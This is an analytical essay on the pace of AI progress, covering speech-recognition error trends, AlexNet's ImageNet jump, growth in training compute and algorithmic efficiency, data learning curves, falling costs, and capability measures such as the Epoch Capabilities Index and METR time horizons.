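Other groups' results suggest the larger figure was not a fluke. *Deep Speech* reprints a comparison by another team, which trained both kinds of system on about 300 hours of Switchboard calls. The error rate fell from 18.6% to 12.6% on Hub5'00-SWB and from 33.0% to 24.1% on CallHome, jumps of 0.39 and 0.31. But the gains were largest for telephone conversation. For the other four tasks that Hinton and colleagues reviewed, the same calculation gives 0.07 to 0.26.

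Converting these jumps into years of progress requires the rate of progress before them. From Cambridge's 19.3% in 2000 to the 17.1% published by 2011, the logarithm of the error rate fell by 0.12 in eleven years, or 0.011 a year, which is a 1.1% yearly reduction in errors. At that rate, the jump of 0.06 equals about five and a half years of progress, well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

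Dividing 0.38 by the same rate gives 35 years, but that calculation mixes two kinds of system. The plain Gaussian-mixture system of 2011 made more errors than Cambridge's competition entry of 2000, so it was not part of the trend in best results. A fairer calculation would use the trend for plain systems. Hain and colleagues report that the 2000 entry had an error rate of 25.5% on these calls after its second pass, before it adapted its acoustic models to each speaker. If that is roughly comparable to the 23.6% of 2011, plain recognisers had improved by only 0.7% a year, and the network's gain equalled more than fifty years of progress at that rate.

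That number is less impressive than it sounds, because the teams that competed in official tests put much of their effort into adaptation and extra passes. One would therefore expect slow progress in the accuracy of a plain recogniser, which lacks those refinements. AI Impacts avoids measures that matter to almost nobody, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, because it expects many uninteresting jumps in them. The accuracy of a plain recogniser did matter more than that, since a company with millions of users can't run six passes over every recording.

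The smaller figure is also uncertain, because the 17.1% system used technology that was several years old by 2011. Chen and colleagues had already trained on 2,100 hours of calls for the 2004 evaluation. If a team could have built the 17.1% system in 2005, the old rate would have been about 2.4% a year. The network's extra 0.06 would then equal two and a half years of progress at the old rate, but it took six years, so the network would be behind the old trend. Cambridge had also reached 16.4% in 2002, although it had access to the test recordings during development. The 2011 network improved on that result by 0.02 after nine years.

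The 2011 jump was therefore in the accuracy that a fairly simple recogniser could reach with 309 hours of speech, not in the record for this test.

### Did progress become faster?

The case for a change in slope is stronger. The error rate fell from 16.1% in 2011 to 5.1% in 2017, a drop of 1.15 in its logarithm, or 0.19 a year. That is about 17% fewer errors each year, compared with 1.1% in the calculation for 2000 to 2011. Switching to a network had lowered the logarithm by 0.38, which equals only two years of progress at the new pace. Three-quarters of the logarithm's total fall, from the plain system's 23.6% to 5.1%, came after the switch.

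However, the 1.1% rate is an average over a decade that began with quick gains and then had very few. The table gives yearly rates for shorter periods, each based on systems tested on the same recordings.

| Recordings | Period | WER at start | WER at end | Average yearly reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 telephone test | 1998–2000 (18 months) | 39.5% | 35.0% | 8% |
| Hub5'00-SWB | 2000–2002 | 19.3% | 16.4% | 8% |
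| 2003 telephone test | 2003–2004 | 20.4% | 16.1% | 21% |
| Hub5'00-SWB | 2011–2017 | 16.1% | 5.1% | 17% |
| Hub5'00-SWB | 2017–2021 | 5.1% | 4.3% | 4% |

Error rates fell faster in the best year of the Gaussian-mixture era than they did on average after 2011. But that year's improvement came partly from using about ten times as much training speech. Repeating that increase every year would have been impossible, since it would have required more than two billion hours of transcribed conversation by 2010. The decline of 8% a year around 2000 is a better guide to what Gaussian mixtures could sustain. If the error rate had fallen that fast from 17.1% in 2011, it would have been about 10.5% in 2017, roughly twice the actual figure.

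The choice of dates can hide the change completely. Looking back over two decades, Saon and colleagues picked out error rates of 19.3% in 2000, 15.2% in 2004 and 8.0% in 2015. On these figures, errors fell by just under 6% a year both before and after 2004. But the later average combines several years with hardly any official results and the fast years that followed. The 15.2% also comes from a different set of recordings. Xiong and colleagues similarly write of a mid-2000s plateau of around 15% on Switchboard. If that were a result on Hub5'00-SWB, the 2011 network would have had a higher error rate than the systems of the mid-2000s.

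Changes in training data complicate the comparison too. The Cambridge system of 2000 was trained on 265 hours of speech and the 17.1% system on 2,000 hours, so the old trend was slow even with more than seven times as much data. Over the new trend, training data grew from 309 hours to about 2,000, so some of the 17% a year must come from the extra speech.

More training speech helped the networks, but they improved much faster than Gaussian mixtures even without it. When acoustic training used only the original Switchboard calls, about 260 to 310 hours of speech, the best networks had error rates of 16.1% in 2011 and 10.4% in 2014, according to the comparison by Saon and colleagues, a reduction of about 14% a year. IBM reached 5.0% in 2021, also with 300 hours, which makes the average reduction 11% a year over the decade. Gaussian mixtures had barely improved with this amount of speech, from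 19.3% in 2000 to 18.6% in the comparison reprinted in *Deep Speech*. The 2000 system had the advantage of merging four sets of outputs, so these figures understate the progress of Gaussian mixtures, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

Some of the early improvement came from applying established training methods to neural networks. Gaussian-mixture systems had long used training criteria that scored whole utterances, while Microsoft's first Switchboard network learned frame by frame. In *Scalable minimum Bayes risk training of deep neural network acoustic models*, Kingsbury, Sainath and Soltau (2012) trained deep networks with a whole-utterance criterion. This produced 7% to 13% fewer errors than frame-by-frame training on Switchboard and a collection of noisy Arabic recordings. Their best network had an error rate of 16.4% on the 2003 calls, compared with Microsoft's 18.5%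 a year earlier. A research group can add a refinement like this only once, so the improvement from 2011 to 2012 alone would have been a poor basis for a forecast.

The faster pace on Hub5'00-SWB lasted about six years. After 2017, errors fell by only 4% a year, although faulty reference transcripts exaggerate the slowdown. Correcting the transcripts lowered IBM's error rate by 1.7 percentage points. If the same amount is subtracted from every score, errors fell by 21% a year from 2011 to 2017 and by 6% to 7% a year afterwards. On the less familiar recordings from 2002 and 2004, IBM's error rates fell by about 7% and 9% a year respectively between 2017 and 2021. Progress on telephone calls had slowed, but by then many researchers had moved on to other tests, whose scores cannot be added to this series.

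### AlexNet and the two-year baseline

AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest looks like a clearer jump, because it beat both the previous year's winner and its own rivals by a wide margin. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011, and 16.4% in 2012. AI Impacts measured the jump on three scales. The table below reproduces the calculation, with error rates written as fractions in the last two rows.

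| Scale | Gain from 2010 to 2011 | Gain from 2011 to 2012 | Jump, after subtracting one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3 years |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 0.089 | 0.453 | 4 years |
| 1 divided by the error rate | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6 years |

AI Impacts considered the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error rate more plausible measures of progress than the raw rate, since reducing errors from 50% to 49% is easier than reducing them from 2% to 1%. On every scale, though, the jump was equivalent to less than ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

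This doesn't establish that AlexNet was a modest advance. The contest had run only twice before, so the earlier trend rests on a single difference of 2.4 percentage points. AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". The difference could reflect steady progress in image recognition or teams getting used to a new contest.

The best 2012 entry that didn't use a deep network scored 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. Conventional methods had therefore improved by an average of one point a year since 2010. Measured against that trend, AlexNet was about 10 years ahead on the raw scale, 13 on the logarithmic scale and 17 on the reciprocal scale. Adding this one year of results roughly triples the jump and puts it above the threshold on two of the three scales. This method departs from AI Impacts' rule of using the best result at each date, but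 it gives a reasonable estimate of where the field would have been without AlexNet.

A short baseline can show that a result was far outside what competitors were achieving at the time, but not how fast the field normally improved. The size of a jump, measured in years of progress, depends directly on that rate. If conventional methods had improved by only a tenth of a point a year, even the hundred-year threshold would be easy to cross.

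The results after 2012 are more informative. AlexNet reduced the winning error rate by 36% in one year, and the rate then fell by an average of 36% a year to 6.7% in 2014. AlexNet's gain does not stand out from those of the next two years, and three years of such gains are better described as a change in slope than as a one-time jump. Nobody could have distinguished the two in 2012, which is why AI Impacts has a rule of waiting for a second surprising result.

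### Jumps in other tasks

By early 2017, there were enough results in other areas of AI for a rough comparison. Deep learning had produced visible jumps in speech and image recognition, but not in strategy games or most language tasks. It was unclear whether it had produced jumps in translation and Atari games.

In chess, the ratings of the best programs had risen in a roughly straight line for years. The one obvious jump, in 2008, came from faster hardware and a program that searched possible moves without a neural network. Giraffe, a deep learning program from 2015, was rated 2412, about as strong as the best programs of the late 1990s. In Go, AlphaGo was far stronger than its predecessors but also used far more hardware and data. Each doubling of its hardware added at most a roughly constant number of rating points, so it was hard to tell how much of its lead came from the new method.

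Language tasks had mostly improved steadily, without much help from deep networks. On analogy questions from an American college entrance test, programs had gradually reached about the level of the average applicant, and none of the leading ones used deep learning. Scores for choosing the sentence that answers a question jumped in about 2006, eight years before neural networks were first used for the task, and the networks' scores were only in line with the earlier trend. The best program for recognising paraphrases did not use a deep network either.

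Translation had no usable earlier trend for comparison because the tests covered different languages. Google's neural translator scored about 40 BLEU from English into French and 26 from English into German, while the main public contest of earlier years had tested other languages, such as Arabic and Chinese. Atari games had too little history before deep learning to set a baseline.

On a logarithmic scale, ImageNet results improved roughly linearly from 2010 to 2016, apart from the jump in 2012. People thought image recognition was slowing down as it approached human performance because they were looking at charts of raw accuracy, and one observer who had publicly said so withdrew the claim. Several other image collections show similar steady progress. A possible exception is handwritten digits, where the best error rate fell from about 0.7% to 0.4% in the five years after 1998 but took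 another ten years to reach 0.23%, which is slower even on the logarithmic scale.

Several of these verdicts were soon out of date. By the end of 2017, AlphaGo Zero had far surpassed the original AlphaGo, and its successor AlphaZero had beaten one of the strongest conventional chess programs. From 2018, networks pretrained on large amounts of text got the best scores on the standard language tests. Speech recognition had seemed far from human accuracy at the start of 2017, but by August a system built by Xiong and colleagues had matched IBM's best human transcriber on Switchboard. When a task had shown no jump by early 2017, it was often only because researchers had not yet found the right way to use deep networks on it.

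### What researchers said about the pace

Researchers' impressions are further, though weak, evidence. Starting in 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers he met how far their subfield had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years, and whether progress was speeding up. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) collects the answers. According to its summary, only one respondent had seen acceleration, and that was in the slowest-moving subfield.

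That was true when the page first appeared in December 2014, but Hanson added more answers up to 2017 and the summary stayed the same. Nine entries in the current table include an answer about acceleration. Four of these answers are positive, three are close to zero and two are negative. Three of the positive answers, in data analysis, language and robotics, date from 2015 or 2016.

Nine answers from people Hanson happened to meet can't establish a trend, and none of them was about speech recognition. The closest thing to an assessment of progress in speech came from Peter Norvig of Google, who, according to AI Impacts, agreed that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years. He did not say whether this large improvement was steady or sudden.

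A larger survey in 2016 asked machine learning researchers whether progress in their field had been faster in the first or the second half of their career. Of those who responded, 67% chose the second half and only 10% the first. This is weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks, because the median respondent had been in the field for just six years. That person was comparing roughly 2010 to 2013 with 2013 to 2016, and had no experience of the years before deep learning. If the respondents' impressions were accurate, progress was faster in the years after AlexNet than in the years that included it, which fits a change in slope better than a single jump. But the field was also growing quickly and attracting a lot of attention, and researchers could easily have mistaken more papers for faster progress.

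## What drove the faster pace: compute, data and methods

Errors on Hub5'00-SWB fell by about 17% a year between 2011 and 2017, roughly twice the pace of Gaussian-mixture systems around 2000. Over those years, researchers collected more speech, used far more computing power and designed better networks. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because each made the others more useful.

### How to divide the credit

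The effect of more data is hard to separate from the effect of more training compute (the total number of operations), because training on ten times as much speech takes ten times as many operations even if the network stays the same size.

Researchers measure better methods by how much compute they save. If a new method reaches the old accuracy with a fifth of the operations, its compute-equivalent gain is 5. Multiplying the actual compute by this gain gives the "effective compute". Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so each factor's share can be calculated.

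If the gain from a new method depends on scale, there is no unique way to divide progress between compute and methods. Suppose a new method multiplies effective compute by 5 in a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, and this gain grows fourfold with every thousandfold increase in compute. At 10²² operations the gain is 80. A laboratory that goes from the old method at 10¹⁶ operations to the new one at 10²² multiplies its effective compute by 80 million, or 7.9 powers of ten. More compute with the old method would have given 6 of these, and the new method without more compute would have given 0.7. The other 1.2 required both, so any rule for dividing them is a convention.

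This happens when the new method improves faster with compute than the old one. If error falls as C^(−a) with the old method and as C^(−b) with the new one, the gain is proportional to C^(b/a − 1), where C is the compute used with the new method. In the example, a is five-sixths of b.

### Training compute

In *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), OpenAI estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems. When a paper described its network in enough detail, the company counted the additions and multiplications. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that GPUs ran at a third of full speed. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷ and 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations. Between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, training compute grew 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. In earlier systems, going back to 1959, it had doubled about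 every two years.

OpenAI's sample was small and consisted of systems that used a lot of compute for their time. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 milestone systems and found that compute doubled every 21 months before 2010 and every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022. The pre-2010 figure rests on only 19 systems spread over 58 years. A separate group of very large systems, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, used at least a hundred times as much compute as the rest, and compute in that group doubled about every ten months. OpenAI had found a much shorter doubling time of 3.4 months, which Sevilla and colleagues attribute to its small sample and its assumption that all the systems followed one trend.

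In these data, the growth rate of compute changed around 2010, without a sudden jump in compute itself. The new rate is almost the same whether the second period starts in 2010 or 2012. Error rates on Switchboard and ImageNet followed a similar pattern.

The growth has continued. The research group Epoch AI estimates it at 4.4 times a year since 2010 and attributes most of it to higher spending. For the largest language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives a rate of 5 times a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

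The same page gives figures that separate the effect of spending from that of better chips. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together these give 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the observed 5-fold, so spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale. With flat spending, compute would have doubled about every 1.7 years, almost exactly the pace before 2010. The switch from CPUs to GPUs was a large one-off gain in hardware, but chips alone can't explain fifteen years of faster growth.

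OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in 2018. It found that custom hardware had helped, but the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Most of the results it examined from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, while the large ones from the next two years used 10 to 100. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the AI company Anthropic's computing bill came to almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023, although this includes the cost of running models for customers.

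Speech recognition seems to have followed the trend, but more slowly. Ten passes through the training data would have taken about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations for Microsoft's 2011 Switchboard network. IBM's 2017 convolutional network trained for about 80 days on two graphics cards. If each card could perform 5 × 10¹² operations a second, the low end of OpenAI's range for 2014 to 2016, and ran at a third of that speed, the training took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is about 75 times as many as six years earlier, or a doubling roughly every year. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of three.

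### Learning curves in data

A learning curve shows how the error rate falls as training data grows. Two simple formulas for H hours of speech are a straight line in the logarithm of the hours,

WER = a − b ln H

and a power law that levels off at a floor e:

WER = cH^(−α) + e

With the first formula, every doubling of the data lowers the error rate by the same number of percentage points. With the second, every doubling removes the same fraction of the errors above the floor. The floor represents errors caused by mumbled words, faulty reference transcripts or a network that is too small, which more data of the same kind can't remove.

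A logarithmic trend and a power law are easy to confuse when data is scarce. If a laboratory measures word error rates of 30.0%, 25.3% and 21.5% with 100, 200 and 400 hours of training data, both 58.1 − 6.13 ln H and 99.5 H^(−0.3) + 5, where H is the number of hours, fit the results to within about 0.3 percentage points. On a small test set, a difference of that size could be noise.

| Hours of training speech | Straight line | Power law with a 5% floor |
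|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.9% | 30.0% |
| 200 | 25.6% | 25.3% |
| 400 | 21.4% | 21.5% |
| 1,600 | 12.9% | 15.9% |
| 12,800 | 0.1% | 10.8% |
| 100,000 | −12.5% | 8.1% |

The formulas' predicted error rates differ by three percentage points at 1,600 hours, and at 12,800 hours one formula predicts almost no errors. That formula is a straight line, which reaches zero at about 13,000 hours and then gives impossible negative error rates. Anyone extrapolating from data alone, as the speech researcher Roger Moore did in 2003, has to choose a curve before there is enough data to tell which one is right.

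For Baidu's Deep Speech 2, Amodei and colleagues trained a network of fixed size on different amounts of English speech. The word error rate was 29.2% with 120 hours, 13.8% with 1,200, 11.7% with 2,400, 9.5% with 6,000 and 8.5% with 12,000. When fitted to the three smallest amounts, a straight line against the logarithm of hours predicts 1.0% at 12,000 hours, while a power law with a floor predicts 8.7%. The power law has three adjustable numbers, so it fits any three such points exactly. The stronger evidence for it is its forecast, which was only 0.2 points off for five times as much data. The fitted floor is about 6%, and part of it may be a limit of the network, which did not grow with the data.

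Hestness and colleagues, also at Baidu, tested the idea more widely in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They found that error fell as a power law of the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech. For speech the exponent was about 0.3, so each doubling of the data removed about 19% of the errors. Two different speech recognisers had nearly the same exponent. Better designs generally lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper, as one would expect if the gain from a method did not depend on scale.

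Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, found that a network's error in predicting upcoming sound fell as a power law toward a floor, over a hundredfold range of both data and network size. They did not measure word errors. Gu, Shivakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Discriminative Speech Recognition Rescoring Models*, found that word errors followed a power law over a similar range when a language model reranked candidate transcripts. Starting from a model already trained on ordinary text reduced the data needed.

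Some newer studies model error rates with a plain power law that has no floor. *OWLS* (2025) does this for the WER of multilingual recognisers, using network size or compute. *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription* (2025) does it for versions of Whisper, using network size and hours of song. Its formula closely matches the measured error rates, but it was fitted to those same results, so the match is weak evidence about larger amounts of data. A plain power law may be adequate while the error rate is far above its floor, as it probably is for sung Patois.

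Whisper's error rate in English seemed to level off as its training data grew. A medium-sized model averaged 30.5% errors on English tests with about 3,400 hours of training audio and 10.9% with 54,000 hours. More than twelve times as much audio again lowered the average only to 9.9%. Radford and colleagues suggested that the model might have been too small or trained too briefly for so much audio, or that more data might have little left to add in English. In other languages, which had less training audio to begin with, the last increase still lowered the average error rate from 36.4% to 29.2%.

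Extra training data had a surprisingly similar effect on three kinds of telephone-speech recogniser. IBM's Gaussian-mixture system of 2004, Microsoft's convolutional network of 2016 and IBM's end-to-end networks of 2021 each started with 300 to 360 hours of speech, and each made about 14% fewer errors when trained on roughly six or seven times as much. But Baidu's first end-to-end recogniser, which had to learn almost everything from its recordings, made nearly 40% fewer errors after a similar increase.

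On a logarithmic scale, a 14% reduction in the error rate is only about an eighth of the improvement on Hub5'00-SWB between 2011 and 2017. This probably understates the effect of more data, since a bigger training set also makes a bigger network worthwhile. But at least for telephone calls, most of the faster pace came from something other than more transcribed speech.

### Better methods

In a 2013 study of fields such as chess, Go, factoring large numbers and scheduling, Grace found that gains from better algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware. Read as growth rates, this means that if better hardware made a task 100 times faster, better algorithms made it another 10 to 100 times faster. The improvements were mostly small and frequent, and together they produced fairly smooth progress.

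In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) at OpenAI reported that by 2019 a neural network could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less training compute than AlexNet needed in 2012. They calculated that chips improving at the rate of Moore's law would have cut the training cost 11-fold over the same seven years.

Methods therefore improved faster than chips but more slowly than training compute, which also grew through higher spending. At a doubling every 5.7 months, training compute would have risen about 27,000-fold in those seven years. On a logarithmic scale, the 44-fold gain from methods is little more than a quarter of the combined gain. The 44-fold figure also measures only the reduction in compute needed to repeat an old result. The best networks of 2019 were far more accurate than AlexNet, and nobody knows whether AlexNet's design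 could have matched them or how much compute that would have taken.

Estimates for language models are larger and less certain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to results from more than 200 systems. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, halving every eight months. The transformer, the attention-based design that replaced recurrent networks after 2017, accounted for about a sevenfold reduction, or 20% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

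Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find these gains by experiment. They took a small modern transformer and replaced its parts one at a time with older ones, including its activation functions and the optimiser that adjusts the weights. Most of the newer parts reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested improvements since the LSTM, including the transformer itself, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate savings. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total at this small scale was about 76, far below 22,000.

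The team found the missing gains when it varied the size of the training runs. To reach one level of accuracy, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer, and to reach a higher level it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to the size of 2023's models, the team put the transformer's advantage at 352-fold. A second scale-dependent gain, of 3.7-fold, came from Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 finding named after a DeepMind model. Developers had been making their networks too large for the amount of text they used, and did better when they increased both in equal proportion. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

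The two estimates of the transformer's share of progress over the same period are a fifth and 72%. They differ mostly because the two teams treated scale differently. Gundlach and colleagues also showed that measured progress depends heavily on the comparison chosen. A series of ever larger transformers with one modern refinement gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM, but its advantage over a plain transformer stays at a constant factor of two, with no yearly gain.

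Their large numbers are extrapolated from runs of around 10¹⁶ operations to 1.3 × 10²², and the biggest network they trained had 29 million weights. A small error in either exponent changes the result greatly, although the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team varied the gap between the exponents by 25%. Few people have tried to tune LSTMs for large training runs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The team also ran no experiments on data quality, which could be a serious omission. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) attribute most recent progress in this kind of training to data.

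The evidence from speech recognition is also mixed. Hestness and colleagues found the same scaling exponent for different recognisers, but Droppo and Elibol found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs did. Both findings could be right, because the transformer was too new for Hestness and colleagues to include in their 2017 experiments.

### The cost of a given score

Prices have fallen even faster than training efficiency has risen by these estimates. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest model that reached a given score on each of five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost of answering three-quarters of a set of doctoral-level science questions correctly fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less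 than 18 months later.

The figure of 13 averages very different rates. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached a given score, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

The cost of running a finished model can fall while training gets more expensive. A company may train a small model for much longer than usual to make each answer cheaper. The reverse also happens. An estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite equates the switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with a tenfold increase in training compute, but these models cost much more to run. Price also reflects engineering improvements that operation counts don't measure.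 *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of programs that make better use of a particular chip.

Competition also lowers prices, but *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* points out that it can do so only until they approach the cost of providing the service, while technical progress could continue. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, but only about threefold after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. The threefold figure is close to the one Ho and colleagues found for training, although the two measure different things and may agree by chance.

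Speech recognition shows this trend too. On the Open ASR Leaderboard, one NVIDIA Parakeet model processes 23 times as much speech per second as Whisper large v3 and makes fewer errors.

### Was it simply more compute and data?

If the word error rate (WER) follows a fixed power law in compute, WER ∝ C^(−γ), its logarithm falls in proportion to the growth in the logarithm of compute. Compute doubled more quickly after 2010, so its logarithm grew 3.7 times as fast as before. Errors on telephone speech fell about 2.3 times as fast after 2011 as they had around 2000, so the extra compute would be more than enough to explain the change.

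Other evidence also supports this view. Compute growth sped up at about the same time as progress in the field, while no study described here shows that new methods began to appear faster. AlexNet's basic design dated from 1989, and neural networks had been scoring speech for HMMs since about 1990. Both became competitive after GPUs made large training runs affordable.

But compute grew more slowly in speech than in AI as a whole. With compute doubling every year, the same formula gives a 1.8-fold speed-up, which is a little too small. From 2000 to 2011, errors fell by an average of only 1.1% a year. Compared with that rate, the actual speed-up was about 17-fold, which no plausible growth in compute can explain under a fixed power law.

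The results with Gaussian mixtures are stronger evidence against the claim. These models barely improved between 2000 and 2011, even though they had far more training speech and parallel computing was already available. Deep networks kept improving for a decade on the same set of about 300 hours of calls, so more transcribed speech can't explain those gains, though more compute might.

Spending also rose partly because methods improved. A laboratory has little reason to pay for a training run ten times as large if accuracy will hardly change. Deep networks kept improving with size, which justified larger runs, and this in turn gave an advantage to designs that did best at scale, such as the transformer. Faster growth in compute is probably the main reason the new pace lasted, but it would have improved the speech recognisers of 2005 much less.

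The pace is vulnerable because it depends on spending. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half the rate of the largest training runs. Those runs must therefore last longer or use a growing share of the world's chips. If budgets stopped rising, compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, and any gains that appear only at larger scales would slow too.

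## Have general-purpose models sped up since 2024?

On the most widely used measures, general-purpose AI models have improved about twice as fast since 2024 as before. The change coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. But most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, and few earlier results are available for comparison.

### Putting many tests on one scale

Hub5'00-SWB was useful for nearly two decades because every recogniser did the same task and none got close to zero errors. A general-purpose model writes programs, solves equations and answers questions about biology, so no single test covers everything it does. Most tests also stop being informative quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that weak models all score near 0% on a test and strong ones all score near 100%, even when their abilities differ widely. A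 test can only separate the models in between, and models now pass through that range very quickly.

Their solution was to combine the tests. Each model gets an ability θ, and each test gets a difficulty b and a slope a, which determines how fast scores rise with ability. With a logistic curve, the expected score is

p = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The hidden units of the early speech networks used the same S-shaped function. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the test scores 50%. Rearranging the formula gives a model's ability from its score:

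θ = b + ln(p / (1 − p)) / a

Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 73% on the easy test, so its ability is 1. Model B scores 98.2% on the easy test, so its ability is 4. B also scores 73% on the hard test, so that test has a difficulty of 3. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 98.2%, so its ability is 7. A and C have no test in common, but because B took both tests, we can calculate that C is six units ahead of A.

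The step from A to B raised the score on the easy test by 25 percentage points. The equal step from B to C would have raised it by less than two, so a reader who saw only a chart of that test would wrongly conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to real results. Ho and colleagues estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, using about 200 models and 40 tests. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number oversimplifies what a model can do, and that developers can optimise a model for particular tests. In their simulations, the method reliably detected a twofold speed-up within two to three months.

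### The 50% time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to picture. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The calculation uses the same kind of S-curve, with the logarithm of the human time t as the difficulty:

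p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here h is the horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Exponential growth in h appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons with 228 tasks instead of 170. GPT-4 (March 2023) had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) had one of 320 minutes. The best horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days counting only models since 2023, and every 89 days counting only models since 2024.

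The choice of tasks affects these rates. In the new estimates, the horizons of two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR attributes the drop in its estimate of the doubling time since 2023, from 165 days to 131, to shifts like these.

Estimates of the newest models' horizons are also very imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the model could already do nearly all the tasks. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others would take.

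Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for them changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but raising every horizon by a similar proportion shifts the trend line up without making it much steeper. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

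### Eight curves and four measures

In its first study of the question, with data to December 2025, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the record ECI scores. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast. Epoch AI also found that growth in METR's horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

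Only 17 models set ECI records in those four years, so the size of the speed-up was uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times. The study also compared the bent line only with a single straight line, so it did not test whether progress had been speeding up gradually all along.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested more possibilities. It compared eight curves for each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from a programming test called WeirdML V2. In each curve, y is the score and t is the time since the first result.

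| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or a line with one breakpoint | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
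| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit past results closely and still forecast badly, so the researchers fitted each curve to the early results only and measured how far its predictions were from the results over the next six months. They then added one more result to the early set and repeated the test. For the ECI, the first early set ended in June 2024.

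A single straight line predicted the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index poorly. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. Reasoning models had a one-off advantage and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several steadily accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the study could not establish a precise growth rate.

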